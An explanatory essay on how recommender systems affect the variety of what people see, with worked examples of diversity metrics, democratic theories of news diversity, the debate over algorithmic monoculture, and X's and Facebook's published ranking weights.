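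The same problem arises with the Dutch broadcaster's public value score, whose effect depends on its weight. Suppose personal relevance and public value both run from 0 to 1, and the system multiplies public value by a weight and adds the result to relevance. With a weight of 0.01, public value can make up for a difference in relevance of at most 0.01, so it does little more than break ties. With a weight of 1, a programme that scored 0.6 on both would outrank one with perfect relevance and no public value. Staff could describe the system in the same words with either weight.

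People may also describe their work more favourably than a colleague would, or leave out things their employer wants to keep secret. Yan and colleagues let interviewees choose written notes instead of a recording because some feared revealing confidential information. Seaver spent a long time among developers, so he had more chances to compare what people said with what they did, but his study was still about how they thought. He told CaMP Anthropology that nobody should assume engineers' goals "translate neatly into broad cultural consequences".

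*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) gives a reason to take that warning seriously. It reports a field experiment on a platform that changed its recommendations as part of a campaign for users' digital well-being. The change forced the system to try content it would not otherwise have shown, and the system kept learning from users' responses. The evidence suggests that this learning reversed the intended effect, because trying new content could help the system match content to users better, which raised engagement. The experiment measured behaviour rather than well-being, so it does not show whether users were better off. An interviewer who spoke only to the campaign's designers would have recorded a sincere concern for well-being and missed the reversal.

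## Why would less varied recommendations matter, and to whom?

A change in recommendations can help some people and hurt others. In the six-film example, the engineer's rule gave Ana, Ben and Chloe a second genre each, which may have pleased them. All three users now had Comedy 1 on their lists, so they had a film to talk about together. But the makers of Comedy 2, Documentary 2 and Thriller 2 lost their only recommendations. Whether the rule was an improvement depends on how much each group's interests count.

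### Users, makers, the service and the public

Users want help finding things they would not have found alone, and a list of near-identical items gives them little of that help. Repetition can also do harm. TikTok says it breaks up runs of videos about extreme dieting or sadness because one such video may be fine but a cluster may not be, as quoted in *What is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?* (Bengani, Stray and Thorburn, 2023). Users also have an interest in autonomy, separate from satisfaction. Someone can enjoy a narrow feed and still have little real choice, because they don't know what the system left out.

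Creators need people to see their work before they can earn from it. Streaming services typically pay musicians according to how often people play their songs, so popularity bias reduces the income of less popular musicians. Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, add that it can reinforce existing inequalities, such as the underrepresentation of female artists, and can push creators to censor themselves to suit the algorithm. In a simulated social network, *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) found that ranking by popularity left more than two in three creators with no recommendations at all, while collaborative filtering still recommended every creator. The result for collaborative filtering may not hold elsewhere, since Bengani and colleagues cite studies in which it drew on only a small set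 of sources.

Other people depend on the makers of recommended items. A songwriter earns royalties when someone else's recording of their song is played, and a concert venue sells tickets for artists people already know. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) also counts the people an item is about, such as a community in a news story, among those affected.

Less varied recommendations can hurt the service itself, because bored users may leave and makers may stop supplying items that nobody sees. But a service can also have reasons to narrow its recommendations. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* gives the hypothetical example of a streaming company that earns more by favouring popular artists. Schirmer and colleagues, who did their research at Amazon Music, observe that small makers have little power to lobby a platform, whereas platforms do care about users' experience. They therefore measure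 popularity bias from the user's side and expect makers to benefit as well. Makers benefit only as far as their interests coincide with users' interests. If most listeners prefer hits, a system that matches their tastes perfectly will still leave obscure musicians with few plays.

Finally, the public has an interest in what its members know about each other and shared problems. Nieman Lab (2023) reported survey results showing that, on average across selected countries, 48% of people worried that more personalised news would make them miss important information, and 46% worried about missing challenging viewpoints. These figures do not show that people had missed anything.

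### Four kinds of variety in news

How much variety the public needs, and of what kind, depends partly on what citizens are supposed to do in a democracy. *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (Helberger, 2019) compares four views of the citizen's role.

On a *liberal* view, good citizenship mostly means voting. People need enough information to vote sensibly and a warning when something goes badly wrong, but otherwise they may read what they like, including celebrity news. Popular ideas can have more prominence than unpopular ones, since nobody has a right to an audience. Helberger suggests that a filter bubble, in which a person sees only what matches their existing interests, could become an "expertise bubble" that helps a knowledgeable citizen learn more. This defence of less varied recommendations holds only if users can find political news elsewhere and advertisers or parties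 do not use the system to manipulate them.

On a *participatory* view, citizens share in running their community, so they need to understand the main issues, including those they would not have chosen to read about. A recommender system should therefore represent the main political views roughly in proportion to their place in society. It may also nudge a sports fan towards politics and recommend emotional or activist writing to get people involved.

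On a *deliberative* view, people work out what they think by engaging with those who disagree. Recommendations should therefore give equal space to different views, including minority views, and be calm in tone. What counts as varied also depends partly on the reader, because an article that challenges one reader may only confirm what another already believes. To provide this kind of variety, a system has to know something about each reader's opinions, which reduces readers' privacy.

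On a *critical* view, public debate already favours powerful groups, and a proportional or polite selection will tend to preserve their advantage. The recommender should therefore give extra prominence to marginalised people, including when they are angry or provocative. Helberger thinks such a system is unlikely to develop under normal market conditions, but that it could suit campaigning organisations or public broadcasters.

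Suppose a reader likes football, rarely opens political stories and usually agrees with the governing party, which wants to limit rent increases. The feeds below are invented but follow Helberger's descriptions.

| View of democracy | Four stories for this reader |
|---|---|
| Liberal | Three football stories and a short alert that parliament will vote on rents this week |
| Participatory | A guide to the rent law, the main parties' positions, a lively report on how tenants and landlords are organising, and one football story |
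| Deliberative | The best argument against the law, the best argument for it, a discussion between two economists who disagree, and background on a similar law abroad |
| Critical | An evicted migrant's account, a homeless campaigner's attack on both sides, a report from a neighbourhood that newspapers seldom visit, and an essay against private landlords |

The liberal feed contains no arguments about the rent law, so a believer in participatory democracy would think it fails the reader. A liberal might object that the other three feeds treat the reader like a pupil. Staff at Dutch public media disagreed in a similar way. Some wanted a selection to mirror society, which is close to the participatory view, and others wanted it to counteract society's imbalances, which is close to the critical view.

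Helberger concludes that there is no "gold standard" for diverse recommendations. Even a single theory can support judging a bubble good or bad. A bubble may keep people from learning what their neighbours think, but it may also help members of a marginalised group find each other and gain the confidence to speak publicly. Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, turn such theories into metrics. Other theories could be added to Helberger's four. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* (2022) argues that researchers have relied too heavily on liberal and deliberative theories and neglected agonism, which values open conflict between political opponents.

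### The case for narrower recommendations

Some people want a narrow range of recommendations. Bengani and colleagues note that one listener may be happy with a small set of popular artists while another enjoys exploring. In a 2025 podcast about its survey of news audiences, the Reuters Institute reported that people who were comfortable with personalised news often said it was more relevant and saved them time. Some also trusted algorithms to be less biased than human editors.

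Schirmer and colleagues use a similar idea in their definition of popularity bias. They compare the popularity of a user's past choices with that of the recommendations, and count only a mismatch as bias. Under this definition, recommending hits to someone who has always played hits is not biased, but recommending obscure songs to them would be. The difficulty is that past choices can be part of a feedback loop, since a person may have played mostly hits because the system suggested little else.

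It helps to let people choose how varied their recommendations are. In *Beyond Centralization*, Slokom and Bellogin (2026) gave 22 people a film recommender for 53 days and let them switch between two modes. One ranked films only by personal fit, and the other drew 60% of its list from a range of genres. Users clicked on 65.37% of the recommendations in the first mode and 62.07% in the second. Slokom and Bellogin conclude that people prefer personalisation and that variety works best as an option. The evidence for this preference is weak, because there were only 1,867 recommendations in total and a gap this small could be due to chance. The result could equally suggest that a recommender can give more than half its list to a range of genres and lose very few clicks.

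More variety can also mean worse recommendations. In *Exploration on Demand* (2025), a test with 300 simulated users and 20,000 items, a mechanism that looked beyond users' familiar interests made lists more varied and surprising, but clearly less relevant. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) shows why a designer should not simply maximise variety. People in this study rated several types of shopping recommendation, and irrelevant products scored highest on diversity and lowest on relevance, while exact matches scored the reverse. Substitutes and complements, such as another brand of shoe or a pair of running socks for someone looking for running shoes, came in between, and people still rated them above average for how likely they were to buy them. So some kinds of variety reduce relevance only a little, and Bengani and colleagues note that consuming a wider range can even improve retention.

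It can also be good for everyone to watch or read the same thing. A hit gives strangers a subject of conversation, and a widely read news story gives voters a common set of facts to argue about. Helberger raises the related concern that deliberative recommenders would need to recreate common spaces in a fragmented media environment. The Reuters Institute mentions the compromise of keeping the day's big stories prominent for everybody and personalising the rest.

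Two popular complaints about recommender systems are in tension. People who fear filter bubbles think users see too little in common, while people who fear homogenisation think they see too much. Both can be right if users become more alike within groups while the groups become more different from each other, or if the complaints concern different services. But a change that reduces one problem may well make the other worse.

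### The dispute over algorithmic monoculture

The fear that people will have too much in common resembles a concern in research on hiring and lending about *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or very similar ones. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole harvest if every field contains the same crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) begin with the worry that people increasingly enjoy the same songs and films, then turn to employers. They show that a shared algorithm can lower the quality of decisions even when no such disaster occurs.

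In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order, taking the highest candidate still available on their ranking. If the firms share a ranking, the second has to take the next name on a list that may be wrong, whereas making its own ranking would add new information.

For example, suppose there are three candidates, and each pair that a ranking puts in the wrong order makes that ranking half as likely. The correct order then has weight 1, the two orders with one mistake have weight 1/2, the two with two mistakes have weight 1/4, and the reverse order has weight 1/8. If the firms share one ranking, they hire the best two candidates 57% of the time. If each firm makes its own, equally accurate ranking, they hire the best two 60% of the time.

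Suppose the shared algorithm is slightly more accurate than either firm's own ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under certain conditions and at some level of accuracy, each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, but the two would hire better people overall if neither used it.

A second worry is that the same applicant could be rejected everywhere. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4 million applications to 156 employers that used one vendor's screening algorithms. Of the people who applied to ten positions, the algorithms rejected 4% from all ten, which is more than chance would predict. In an earlier experiment, other researchers sent fictitious applications to 108 large firms and found that applicants were rejected everywhere about as often as chance would predict. The vendor's models were similar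 enough to produce repeated rejections, but when Bommasani and colleagues ran 939 applicants through 495 of them, every applicant passed at least 52.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that critics have exaggerated these dangers. (Raghavan is also a co-author of the 2021 paper.) They reply to the worry about exclusion by pointing to the number of jobs. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without, whether or not the employers share an algorithm. The firms cannot all hire the top candidate, so most have to move down the list. Hedden and Raghavan think that passing a first screening does little for someone who still doesn't get the job.

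They accept that separate algorithms can collectively contain more information than a single one of similar quality. In their simulations, however, an algorithm that combined the separate ones chose better candidates than either alternative, though building one may be impractical. They also argue that a firm can gain by looking for good candidates whom its rivals' shared algorithm misses, which limits the damage. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) similarly concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models.

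Hedden and Raghavan find an objection about exploration more persuasive. If a good new option starts with bad luck, people who always choose what looks best will stop trying it, and nobody will learn that it is good. They simulated 1,000 people choosing in turn between two options. Either everyone saw the same record of past results, or separate groups each saw only their own. With more groups, the combined results identified the better option more often, because one group's bad luck did not stop the others from trying that option.

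### From jobs to films and posts

The strongest defence of monoculture in hiring is that 90 employers who share a ranking of 100 candidates still hire 90 different people. This defence does not apply to filmmakers, because 90 viewers who share a ranking of 100 films can all watch the same one, leaving the other 99 without an audience. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge a similar difference in film awards, where every jury could honour the same actor, but they expect juries to avoid this because nobody would watch the later ceremonies. Viewers at home have less reason to differ from one another, and some will choose a film because their friends have seen it.

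Kleinberg and Raghavan's result does not directly apply to recommendations. In their model, the second firm suffers because the first has already hired a candidate, but one person streaming a film does not stop others from watching it. If a shared recommender system gives each viewer better suggestions, all the viewers can benefit. The people who make the films or music may not, and for a musician who depends on streaming income, the stakes can be closer to a job applicant's than to a listener's.

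People can also share an algorithm without sharing a ranking. A list of trending videos is a monoculture in the hiring sense, but a personalised feed can use the same software to give a million people different lists. How much those lists differ has to be measured. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) compared more than 10,000 choices of films, books and podcasts by 348 people with the choices of two AI agents, and found that using agents made choices less distinctive and less diverse.

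The argument about exploration applies best to recommendations, because Hedden and Raghavan's simulation of two options assumes that any number of people can choose the same one, which is more true of films and posts than of jobs. They use Netflix as an example of a platform that could underrate a good item early and then stop showing it. They think this danger is limited, for reasons that also apply here. Large platforms deliberately test items they are unsure about, and people who have unusual tastes or ignore recommendations try things that others would miss. Engineers' settings, such as how many places they reserve for items with little history, partly determine how much this protects a new film.

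## How is a loss of variety measured?

In the six-film example, it was easy to see that each person's list became more varied while the lists as a whole became less varied. A real service produces millions of lists, so researchers summarise them with formulas. Every formula leaves something out, and two formulas can lead to opposite conclusions about the same recommendations.

### Variety within one list

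The most common measure of individual diversity is *intra-list distance*, the average difference between the items in a list. For a list of k items,

intra-list distance = (sum of the distances between all pairs of items) ÷ (k(k − 1)/2)

where k(k − 1)/2 is the number of pairs. Suppose two films have a distance of 0 if they share a genre and 1 if they don't. Ana's original list, Comedy 1 and Comedy 2, scores 0, and the new one, Comedy 1 and Documentary 1, scores 1. A list of two comedies and two documentaries has six pairs, four of which mix genres, so it scores 0.67.

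Someone has to decide how to define the distance between items. Researchers have used genres, ingredients, social tags and the embeddings inside a trained model. Jesse, Bauer and Jannach (2022), in *Intra-List Similarity and Human Diversity Perceptions of Recommendations*, observe that papers often don't discuss this choice in depth, and that it might depend simply on what data a catalogue has.

The order of the list does not affect the score. Five comedies followed by five documentaries score the same as a list that alternates between them, although a user who looks at only the first five items of the first list would see no documentaries. Averaging over users also hides differences between them. If half the users get lists that score 1 and the other half get lists that score 0, the average is 0.5, the same as if everyone's list scored 0.5. *Looking for Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2025)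 therefore favors a standard that requires every user's list to reach a minimum score.

Intra-list distance also takes no account of what the user likes. *Calibration* compares the mix of categories in a list with the mix in the user's past choices. Vrijenhoek and colleagues use a formula by the researcher Harald Steck:

calibration score = Σ p(c) × log₂(p(c) / q(c))

Here p(c) is category c's share of the user's past choices, q(c) is its share of the list, and Σ means the sum over all categories. A score of 0 means the two mixes are identical. If Ana has only ever watched comedies, the original list scores 0. The new list is half comedy, so it scores 1 × log₂(1/0.5) = 1. The rule that gave Ana's list the highest possible intra-list distance also made it fit Ana's history worse. Calibration can't show whether distance or fit matters more, and a perfectly calibrated list may contain no variety.

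### Spread across the catalogue

Measures of aggregate diversity start from each item's share of all recommendations. Suppose two services each have a catalogue of ten items. Service A splits its recommendations equally between two items and never recommends the other eight. Service B gives one item 90% of its recommendations and divides the rest equally among the other nine, which get about 1.1% each.

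*Catalogue coverage* is the number of different items a system recommends, divided by the number it could have recommended. Service A covers 20% of its catalogue and service B covers 100%. An item recommended once counts the same as one recommended often. *Diverse personalized recommendations with uncertainty from implicit preference data* (2019) points out another flaw: a system that recommends items at random can have very high coverage but be extremely inaccurate.

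Economists use the *Gini coefficient* to measure inequality of income. If s stands for an item's share and n for the number of items in the catalogue,

Gini = (sum of the differences in s between all pairs of items) ÷ n

The Gini is 0 when all items get equal shares and near 1 when a few items out of many get almost all the recommendations. In service A, 16 pairs contain a recommended item and an unrecommended one. The shares in each pair differ by 0.5, and these differences add up to 8, so the Gini is 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8. In service B, nine pairs contain the dominant item and a minor one. The shares in each pair differ by about 0.889, which also adds up to 8, so the Gini is again 0.8.

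The Gini also depends on the size of the catalogue. If each service added 90 items and recommended none of them, both Ginis would rise to 0.98, even though nobody's recommendations had changed.

The *Herfindahl–Hirschman index*, or HHI, is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = Σ s²

Service A scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. Service B scores 0.9² plus the squares of nine small shares, or 0.81. Squaring shrinks small shares so much that minor items barely affect the HHI. If service B gave the remaining 10% to one item and dropped the other eight, its HHI would only rise to 0.82.

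*Entropy* measures how hard it is to predict which item the system will recommend next:

entropy = −Σ s × log₂ s

Service A has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a coin toss. Service B has 0.79 bits, because someone who always guessed the dominant item would be right nine times out of ten. Ten equally common items would have 3.32 bits.

| Measure | Service A | Service B | Which looks more varied? |
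|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 20% | 100% | B |
| Gini | 0.80 | 0.80 | Neither |
| HHI | 0.50 | 0.81 | A |
| Entropy | 1.00 bits | 0.79 bits | A |

None of these four measures depends on what the items are, so service A would score the same if its two items were a film and its sequel. *Bayesian-Guided Diversity in Sequential Sampling for Recommender Systems* (2025) describes Rao's quadratic entropy, which uses both the items' shares and the differences between them. It is the average distance between two recommendations picked at random. If the film and its sequel have a distance of 0.1, service A scores 0.05. If all the items in service B have a distance of 1 from each other, service B scores 0.19. Service B is then more varied by this measure, which reverses the result from the HHI and ordinary entropy.

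A team that worries about popularity bias may prefer *average recommendation popularity*, the mean number of past ratings or plays of the recommended items. An increase means the system has shifted towards popular items. A decrease is harder to interpret, because the system may be recommending the same obscure items to everybody. *Ultra accurate personalized recommendation via eliminating redundant correlations* (2008) reports a case in which average popularity was at its lowest but almost all users got the same recommendations.

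### Overlap between users

Homogenisation needs a measure that compares users with each other. The review *Recommender Systems* (2012) gives a simple one. If two users each have a list of L items and share Q of them,

difference between the lists = 1 − Q/L

Researchers average this over all pairs of users. In the six-film example, the average was 1 before the engineer's rule. Afterwards the three pairs of users scored 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so the average fell to 0.33.

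This measure counts only exact matches, so two people who see different romantic comedies count as completely different, just as they would if one saw romantic comedies and the other saw war documentaries. Overlap also depends on the size of the catalogue. Two lists of ten items drawn at random from a catalogue of 20 will share five on average, so a researcher needs to know how much overlap chance alone would produce.

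### Why the choice of measure is a value judgement

If a company had to choose between services A and B, someone who made one of the minor items would probably prefer B, where a million recommendations would include about 11,000 for that item instead of none. Someone who fears that one item will dominate public attention would prefer A. The two can agree on every item's share of recommendations and still disagree about which service is more varied, because they disagree about what variety is for. The measure of variety is therefore value-laden under Kraemer and colleagues' test.

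The company could calculate and publish all the measures, which would at least make the disagreement visible. But it can launch only one service, so the team must give some measures more weight than others. Once a measure becomes a target or a guardrail, engineers will look for changes that improve it. For example, a team with a coverage target could meet it by recommending every neglected item once.

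Some choices of measure are mistakes. For example, a Gini coefficient calculated over all users cannot show whether any one person's list is repetitive. But a team may still have several measures left after ruling out the unsuitable ones. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* recommends asking the people affected whether a measure represents their goals. This would help reveal that a measure of musicians' exposure doesn't capture what musicians want, but it would not settle a conflict between musicians and listeners.

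### Measures for news

All the measures so far would work equally well for any kind of product. A newspaper may care more about which political parties and people appear in its recommendations. In *Recommenders with a mission*, Vrijenhoek and colleagues derived five measures from the liberal, participatory, deliberative and critical views of democracy.

| Measure | What it compares | Original formula |
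|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Topics or difficulty of a user's recommended articles and past reading | Σ p × log(p/q), as above |
| Fragmentation | News stories recommended to different users | 1 − rank-biased overlap |
| Activation | Emotional strength of recommended and available articles | (average strength in the list − average strength among all articles) ÷ 2 |
| Representation | Opinions or parties in the list and among available articles | Σ p × log(p/q) |
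| Alternative voices | Mentions of people from minority and majority groups | (share of all minority mentions that are in the list) ÷ (share of all majority mentions that are in the list) |

Rank-biased overlap compares the first item in two lists, then the first two, then the first three and so on, giving less weight to each further step. The alternative voices measure divides a list's share of all minority mentions by its share of all majority mentions, so a list with 10% of the minority mentions and 5% of the majority mentions scores 2. A score above 1 therefore favours the minority, although one sentence in the paper states that it favours the majority.

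These formulas produce numbers on different scales, and only fragmentation depends on the order of the articles. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, replaced them with one formula that works for all five. It compares two distributions: Q, the mix in the recommended list, and P, the mix in whatever the team has chosen for comparison, such as all available articles or another user's list. An article in position r counts 1/r, because people are less likely to look at articles further down. If M is the midpoint between P and Q,

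score = √(entropy of M − ½ × entropy of P − ½ × entropy of Q)

The score is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

As an example of representation, suppose the governing party and the opposition are equally common in the available articles, so P is (0.5, 0.5). An app recommends four articles about a rent law. The first two mention only the governing party and the last two only the opposition.

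1. The four positions count 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which adds up to 2.083.
2. The governing party's share is 1.5 ÷ 2.083 = 0.72, so Q is (0.72, 0.28).
3. The midpoint M is (0.61, 0.39).
4. The entropies are 0.965 for M, 1 for P and 0.855 for Q.
5. The score is √(0.965 − 0.5 − 0.428) = √0.037, or about 0.19.

Without the adjustment for position, the score would be 0, since each side has two articles. If the app put the opposition's articles second and third, the score would be 0.09.

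Whether a low score is good depends on the target the list is compared with, which an editor has to choose before the score can be interpreted. Suppose the governing party instead gets 80% of the mentions in the available articles, that the app recommends a list that splits mentions evenly, and that position is ignored this time. The list scores 0 against a target of equal shares, which suits the deliberative view. It scores 0.27 against a target that mirrors the available articles, which suits the participatory view, and also 0.27 against the reversed shares that the critical view favours.

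Even the direction of a score can confuse readers. "High" calibration means a close match in *Recommenders with a mission* but a large divergence in RADio. *div2vec* (2020) reports an "intra-list similarity" that rises as the items become less similar.

Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024), in a longer version of *RADio*, tried the measures on data from Microsoft News. They compared four neural recommender systems with one that recommended the most popular articles and one that chose at random. Intra-list distance barely separated the neural systems, which all scored between 0.98 and 0.99, because it compared the words in articles, and almost any two articles have mostly different words. The average calibration score rose from about 0.6 to about 0.8 for the same lists when the researchers used narrow categories such as American football instead of broad ones such as sport.

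Even a careful formula can give misleading results if the data are poor. To estimate alternative voices, the researchers counted a person as a minority voice if software found the name in an article but could not link it to a Wikipedia page. They call this method largely oversimplified. It would count a shopkeeper from the majority who has no Wikipedia page as a minority voice, but not a famous campaigner for minority rights. The formula also treats all parties as equally different, so replacing one left-wing party with another changes the score as much as replacing it with a far-right party. And if the available articles are one-sided, a list that matches them will score 0.

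Researchers have since adapted the measures, sometimes without changing their names. In *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025), the measure called "alternative voices" compares the frames of the recommended articles, meaning the angles from which they present an issue, with those in the user's reading history, and does not take minorities into account.

Newer studies often calculate both general and news-specific measures, and software such as *Informfully Recommenders* (2025) makes this easier. The results can conflict. *D-RDW* (2025) compared a news recommender system of that name with several others and found that it had one of the smallest divergences in article categories but one of the largest in political parties. The study also set its own target values for the Gini and intra-list distance, instead of assuming that perfect equality and maximum distance were best.

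### Do people notice the variety that formulas measure?

Jesse and colleagues showed people lists of seven films or recipes and asked them to rate how diverse each list was, from 1 to 5. They used the answers of 531 people who passed attention checks. They measured similarity in two ways for both films and recipes. One used embeddings learned from people's ratings, and the other compared films by genre, and recipes by ingredients and cooking instructions. The table covers only the lists that a recommendation algorithm generated for randomly chosen users. For each formula, it gives people's average ratings of the lists that the formula scored as most and least varied.

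| | Embeddings | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Films | 4.05 and 3.17 | 4.09 and 3.82 (not statistically significant) |
| Recipes | 4.31 and 4.22 (not statistically significant) | 4.02 and 3.46 |

Embeddings matched people's impressions of films but not of recipes, and descriptions did the reverse. Genre did poorly for films, even though participants named it most often when explaining how they had judged the lists. This result is less certain than the failure of recipe embeddings, because the genre test had only 55 participants and the recipe embedding test had 195. Each type of list also had only one example, so the particular films or recipes may have influenced the results. Still, a team can't assume that a distance that works for one kind of item will work for another.

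Even the formula that worked for films only roughly matched what people noticed. They could tell the medium recommendations from the least varied ones, but not from the most varied. Rearranging a list so that similar items were together or apart also made no detectable difference. An earlier study with lists of twelve items suggested that order might matter, so the seven-item lists used here may have been too short to show the effect.

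Dokoupil, Boratto and Peska (2024), in *User Perceptions of Diversity in Recommender Systems*, instead generated lists for each of their 216 participants from films or books that the person liked. They first showed each person three lists diversified to the same slight degree, one based on genres, one on plot summaries and one on other users' ratings. The genre list was chosen as the most diverse by 101 people, the plot list by 72 and the ratings list by 43. In a later task, people ranked lists by variety, and their rankings matched the order of the diversification settings for 62% of pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

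The formulas also gave conflicting results. On film lists, two measures based on genre had a correlation of 0.8, but a measure based on a trained model's item vectors had a correlation of −0.1 with one based on tags. Dokoupil and colleagues then looked for pairs of lists in which six diversity measures, and a seventh based on low predicted relevance, all gave the same list the higher score. People judged the other list more diverse in 28% of these cases.

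This may be partly because people understood diversity differently. When asked what diverse recommendations meant to them, 59% chose a mixed selection, but 33% chose items very different from what they had consumed before, which intra-list distance does not measure. However, the 33% showed no noticeable difference in behavior in the tasks. Robinson found in *People know how diverse their music recommendations should be; why don’t we?* that listeners have a clear idea of what diversity in music recommendations means to them, so the mismatch need not come from confusion.

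Another possibility is that people mistake irrelevance for variety. Low predicted relevance alone matched people's ordering in 61% of pairs, as often as the best diversity measure did. Dokoupil and colleagues suggest that impressions of irrelevance and variety may overlap when lists are only slightly diversified. If so, users surveyed by a company could report more diversity when its recommendations have only become less relevant.

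A formula for variety can be useful even if users don't notice what it measures. For example, no listener can tell from a single list whether a service has stopped recommending half its musicians. But a company that wants its users to feel less bored should check whether they notice the change in variety.

### Variety shown and variety consumed

Researchers can apply most of these formulas to either the items a system shows or the items people click, play or buy, and the results can differ a great deal. If a system shows someone five comedies and five documentaries and the person watches only the comedies, the entropy of genres is 1 bit for what the system showed and 0 for what the person watched. People's choices can also be more varied than their recommendations, since people who get narrow recommendations can find other things through search or friends.

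On one day in the Microsoft News dataset, for example, sport made up 30% of the articles, 16% of those shown to users and 25% of those they clicked. An estimate of how much sport people chose to read would be too low if it were based only on the articles shown, and clicks alone would not reveal that the site had shown proportionately less sport than the dataset contained.

To find out what a setting does to recommendations, researchers should measure what the system shows, since engineers control that most directly. To find out whether musicians lose income or voters miss important news, they need to measure what people consume. A change in consumption is harder to attribute to a setting, because people's tastes and the day's events also affect it.

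Researchers who measure consumption then have to decide what to count, such as plays or listeners. Suppose a hundred people each play one song once, and one person plays another song a hundred times. Counted by plays, each song has half the total and the HHI is 0.50. Counted by listeners, the first song has 99% and the HHI is 0.98. Play counts are more useful for estimating royalties, and listener counts for estimating how many people have heard each song.

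## How do the weights in a ranking score favour some items over others?

Signal weights are among the easiest settings to examine, because X has published its own. X scores a post by weighted addition:

S = Σ w × p

Here p is the predicted probability of each action and w is its signal weight. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, report that in 2023, when X was still called Twitter, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5. In the weights that X published in August 2026, the weight of a reply was down to 5.0.

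That cut alone can change which post a user sees first. Suppose the weights for retweets and likes stay the same, and a model makes these predictions about one user and two posts.

| | Reply | Retweet | Like | Score, reply weight 13.5 | Score, reply weight 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

Post A could be a joke that people like and share, and post B a question that people want to answer. With the old reply weight, post A scores 13.5 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.47. Post B ranks above post A only when the reply weight is above 6.5.

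Only the ratios between weights matter, since doubling all of them doubles every score and doesn't change the order. In 2023 one percentage point of reply probability counted as much as 27 points of like probability, and now it counts as much as ten points. A weight can't affect the order of two posts with the same predicted probability of the action it applies to. The reply weight can affect the order of A and B only because B is more likely to get a reply.

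### X's published weights

Two guides for people who post on X list the weights in more detail. *How the X (Twitter) Algorithm Works in 2026* (Partridge) gives the weights from April 2023, and *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026) gives those from August 2026.

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Retweet (now called a repost) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
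| Reply | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| Reply that the post's author then engages with | 75 | Not listed |
| Quote (a repost with a comment) | Not listed | 5.0 |
| Copying the post's link | Not listed | 20.0 |
| Asking for less, muting or blocking | −74 | −43.2, −58.8 and −31.2 |
| Reporting the post | −369 | −234 |

X replaced its prediction model between these two releases. It published code for the new system in January 2026 without the values of the weights, which PPC Land's *How X's algorithm silently kills your links without explicitly penalizing them* describes as undisclosed. The August release added them, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Outsiders can't confirm from the code alone that the live service uses these values. The values also change. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm.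 What Does It Tell Us?* notes that Twitter revised its 2023 file soon after releasing it. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, an early reading from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, treated a reply as worth 27 retweets, twice the figure in the table.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the new code, explains that the weights multiply the probability that this viewer will like or report the post. The formula does not count reports that other people have already made. After the August release, some people missed this and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, because they divided the size of the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5. A 1 in 100,000 chance that the viewer will report the post takes about 0.002 off its score, while a 10% chance of a like adds 0.05.

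Rare actions need large weights to have much influence. According to both guides to the 2026 code, X's engineers wrote in a comment that the weights account for how often people take each action as well as how much X values it. This makes it hard to infer the company's values from the weights. A mute has a weight of −58.8 and a block only −31.2, which would be odd if the weights reflected only how much X objects to each action. The weight for copying a link is 40 times the weight for a like. If people copied links 40 times less often than they liked posts, the two actions would contribute equally to the score on average. Choosing equal contributions would still be a value judgement under Kraemer and colleagues' test, but it wouldn't mean that X considers one copied link worth 40 likes.

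Some of X's settings depend on who wrote the post. If the viewer and the author follow each other, X adds 15 to the reply weight for the author's original posts, bringing it to 20. Post B would then score 20 × 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.87, well above post A's 0.30. X therefore cut the weight of replies to strangers and raised it for replies to friends. It also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75. If post A came from a stranger and post B from somebody the viewer follows, A's score would fall to 0.225 and B would rank higher even without the added 15. Other steps reduce the scores of repeated posts by one author and re-rank the list for variety.

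### Facebook's emoji reactions

*Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) cites leaked documents showing that when Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave each five times the weight of a like. A 2% chance of an angry reaction therefore added as much to a post's score as a 2% chance of a "love" or a 10% chance of a like. Facebook's staff found that the high weight on anger led to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content.

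Facebook changed its weights in 2018 to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, warned the company that the change was helping divisive content to spread and so giving publishers a reason to make more of it. According to another leaked document, political parties in Europe felt the change had forced them to be more negative on Facebook and led them into more extreme policy positions. This is the parties' own account, and they have reasons to blame somebody else for their negativity. Still, they describe an effect that an ordinary A/B test would miss, because if a party writes angrier posts in response to a new weight, users in both halves of the test will see them.

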